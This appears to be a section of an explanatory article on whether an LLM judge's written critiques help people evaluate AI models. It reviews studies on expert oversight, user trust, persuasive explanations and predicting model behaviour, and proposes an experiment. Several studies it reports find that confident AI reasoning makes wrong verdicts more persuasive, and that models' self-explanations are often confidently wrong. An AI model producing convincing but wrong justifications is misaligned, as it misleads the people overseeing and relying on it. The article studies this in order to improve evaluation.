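In one example, a biology video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, but they do so before meiosis begins. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one admitted to lacking the knowledge to assess it. The judge's written reason identified the mistake, so the experts knew what to look up, whereas a low accuracy score alone might only have made them suspicious.

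To see whether experts would notice a judge's mistakes, the researchers replaced some of its scores with ones at least two points away. The experts knew the judge could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the judge's correct ones. They caught 29% of the altered scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. If the judge's original reasons stayed beside the altered scores, the mismatch would have made these errors easier to spot than a judge's real mistakes, which usually come with reasons that support them.

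### What ratings of usefulness measure

Yehudai and colleagues asked 12 practitioners to try CLEAR, their tool for turning critiques into a list of issues, on three datasets and then fill in a questionnaire. On average, the participants rated it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 4.25 for being better than their current methods, which for three-quarters of them meant inspecting answers by hand. They rated their trust in the results lower, at 3.83. Some couldn't tell which errors were most serious and asked for severity ratings.

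This is good evidence that the participants liked the tool, but nobody tested whether they had learned anything true about the models. A developer could find an issue list clear and quick to use even if it ranked the issues wrongly. CLEAR produced two conflicting lists for school maths, so at least one of them must have done so. The study also had no group that saw only scores, and neither did the one in which volunteers rated report cards highly.

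People can prefer an explanation that helps them less. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants decided whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated explanation helpful |
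|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

People rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, but they accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other format. They rated the full reasoning helpful least often, although it tied with the two-sided arguments for the highest overall accuracy (60.4%). When people called the full reasoning helpful, 55.8% of their judgments were right, compared with 66.7% when they called it unhelpful.

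Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw nothing. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of 7 points between groups could easily be due to chance, as could the 3.8-point rise in wrong answers accepted with the one-sided argument.

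### Persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that reasons can mislead. Its experiment at Google DeepMind is also closer to judging, because the AI was checking another model's answers. The AI searched the web for evidence about a sentence from one of Gemini's answers, quoted useful passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on the sentence's accuracy. People then judged the sentence themselves after seeing all, some or none of this material.

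The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time. When the AI was right, people were correct 71.3% of the time without its help and 86% of the time when they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict. When it was wrong, the same material made people significantly less accurate than they were without help. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

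People who saw only the search results and quoted passages did better. Their accuracy was 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% without help, though the second difference was not significant. A wrong verdict didn't significantly lower accuracy when shown alone, but it did when shown with evidence and reasoning. This suggests that the evidence and reasoning made wrong verdicts more persuasive, although Jain and colleagues compared each format with no help, not with the verdict alone.

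In a later round, when participants were more practised and better at the task, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with the AI's confidence made them less accurate overall. Critiques that help beginners may therefore hinder experienced evaluators.

Other experiments also suggest that sources help more than arguments. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Applied to critiques, this would mean showing people the passages a judge criticizes before its argument and verdict.

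Showing people arguments for both answers is less certain to help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI's original answers were correct on three of every four questions, and the participants knew it was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before questioning it further. This group did better when the AI's original answer was wrong, but its overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, against 69% for the others). Accepting the AI's original answer every time would have scored 75%. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, opposing arguments neither helped people when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong.

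### Experts who write the first critiques

A developer can also have an expert grade answers before the judge does. In the guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Hamel Husain calls this "critique shadowing" and describes it roughly as follows:

1. Find the person whose judgment matters most, such as a lawyer for a legal assistant.
2. Collect varied examples, starting with about 30 and adding more until no new kinds of failure appear.
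3. Have the expert pass or fail each answer and write a critique that a new employee could understand.
4. Fix the obvious faults in the product, then put some of the expert's critiques into the judge's prompt as examples.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's, and revise the prompt until they agree often enough.

Husain used this method at Honeycomb, a software company whose AI turns plain-language requests into database queries. One request was for a count "per hour", and the AI wrote a query that covered a single hour. According to the critique, the query failed because one hour of data can't show an hourly pattern. A judge without that example might well have passed the query. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time.

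The agreement may be partly due to the judge's influence on Carter. The spreadsheets Husain sent him for review already contained the judge's critiques and verdicts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this kind of influence with 410 annotators. Seeing a model's suggested labels didn't make them faster, but it made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models scored much higher when evaluated against these labels than against labels from people working alone.

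*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A sensible explanation is that the critique brought the four readers' ratings closer together, but four people are too few to prove it. To measure how well a judge agrees with an expert, a developer should therefore have the expert grade new examples without seeing the judge's output.

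The judge's influence can also be useful. Carter said that reading its critiques made him realize he had been inconsistent on some difficult cases. Shankar and colleagues reported in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that people revise their criteria as they grade, because seeing the answers helps them decide what the criteria should be.

If an expert's criteria change halfway through, the early and late verdicts follow different standards. Agreement with the judge could also rise because the expert has adopted the judge's standards. The developer can record each change, ask the expert why they made it, and have them regrade some earlier answers.

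### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict some of its behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-part test of whether an explanation helps with this. A predictor P sees a question x, the model's answer y and a new question x′, and guesses how the model will answer the new question. It then guesses again with the explanation e:

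- without the explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation is useful if the second guesses are right more often than the first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test with both people and models as predictors.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit from the explanations that two Qwen models gave for their own behavior. The predictors were five language models of very different abilities, and none predicted better with the explanations. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. These findings may not apply to human readers, or to critiques in which a judge describes another model rather than itself.

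None of these experiments compares people who read a judge's critiques with people who read only scores. A direct test of interpretability could work like this:

1. A judge scores and critiques a model's answers to several hundred prompts.
2. The researchers randomly divide readers into three groups. One sees the scores, another sees the scores and the critiques, and the third sees the scores with critiques of a different model that has similar scores.
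3. All the readers see the same new prompts and predict whether the model's answers will pass.
4. People who haven't seen the judge's output grade the answers to the new prompts.
5. The researchers compare how often each group predicted correctly.

The third group is needed because any set of critiques might teach readers which prompts are generally difficult. If critiques of a different model help just as much, readers haven't learned much about the model in question. People have to grade the new answers because readers might otherwise learn only to predict how the judge grades.

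Suppose the model passes 80 of 100 new prompts, and 25 of them ask about surveys, like the question about lunchtime walks. Readers who know only the score should predict a pass every time, and they will be right 80 times. Readers who have seen critiques of the model for treating surveys as proof might predict that it will fail all 25 survey questions and pass the rest.

| What is true of the model | Fails on surveys | Fails on other prompts | Correct with score only | Correct with critiques |
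|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys are a weakness | 15 of 25 | 5 of 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Surveys are not a weakness | 5 of 25 | 15 of 75 | 80 | 65 |

Readers make five more correct predictions with the true critique and 15 fewer with the false one. To detect an improvement from 80% to 85% reliably, the researchers would need about 900 independent predictions per group. At 20 predictions each, that would take 45 readers per group. In practice they would need more readers, because predictions by the same person or about the same prompt aren't fully independent.

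The same readers could also choose between two models for a particular job, and the researchers could then check which model does it better. To test whether readers notice when the judge is wrong, the researchers could include wrong verdicts supported by convincing critiques.
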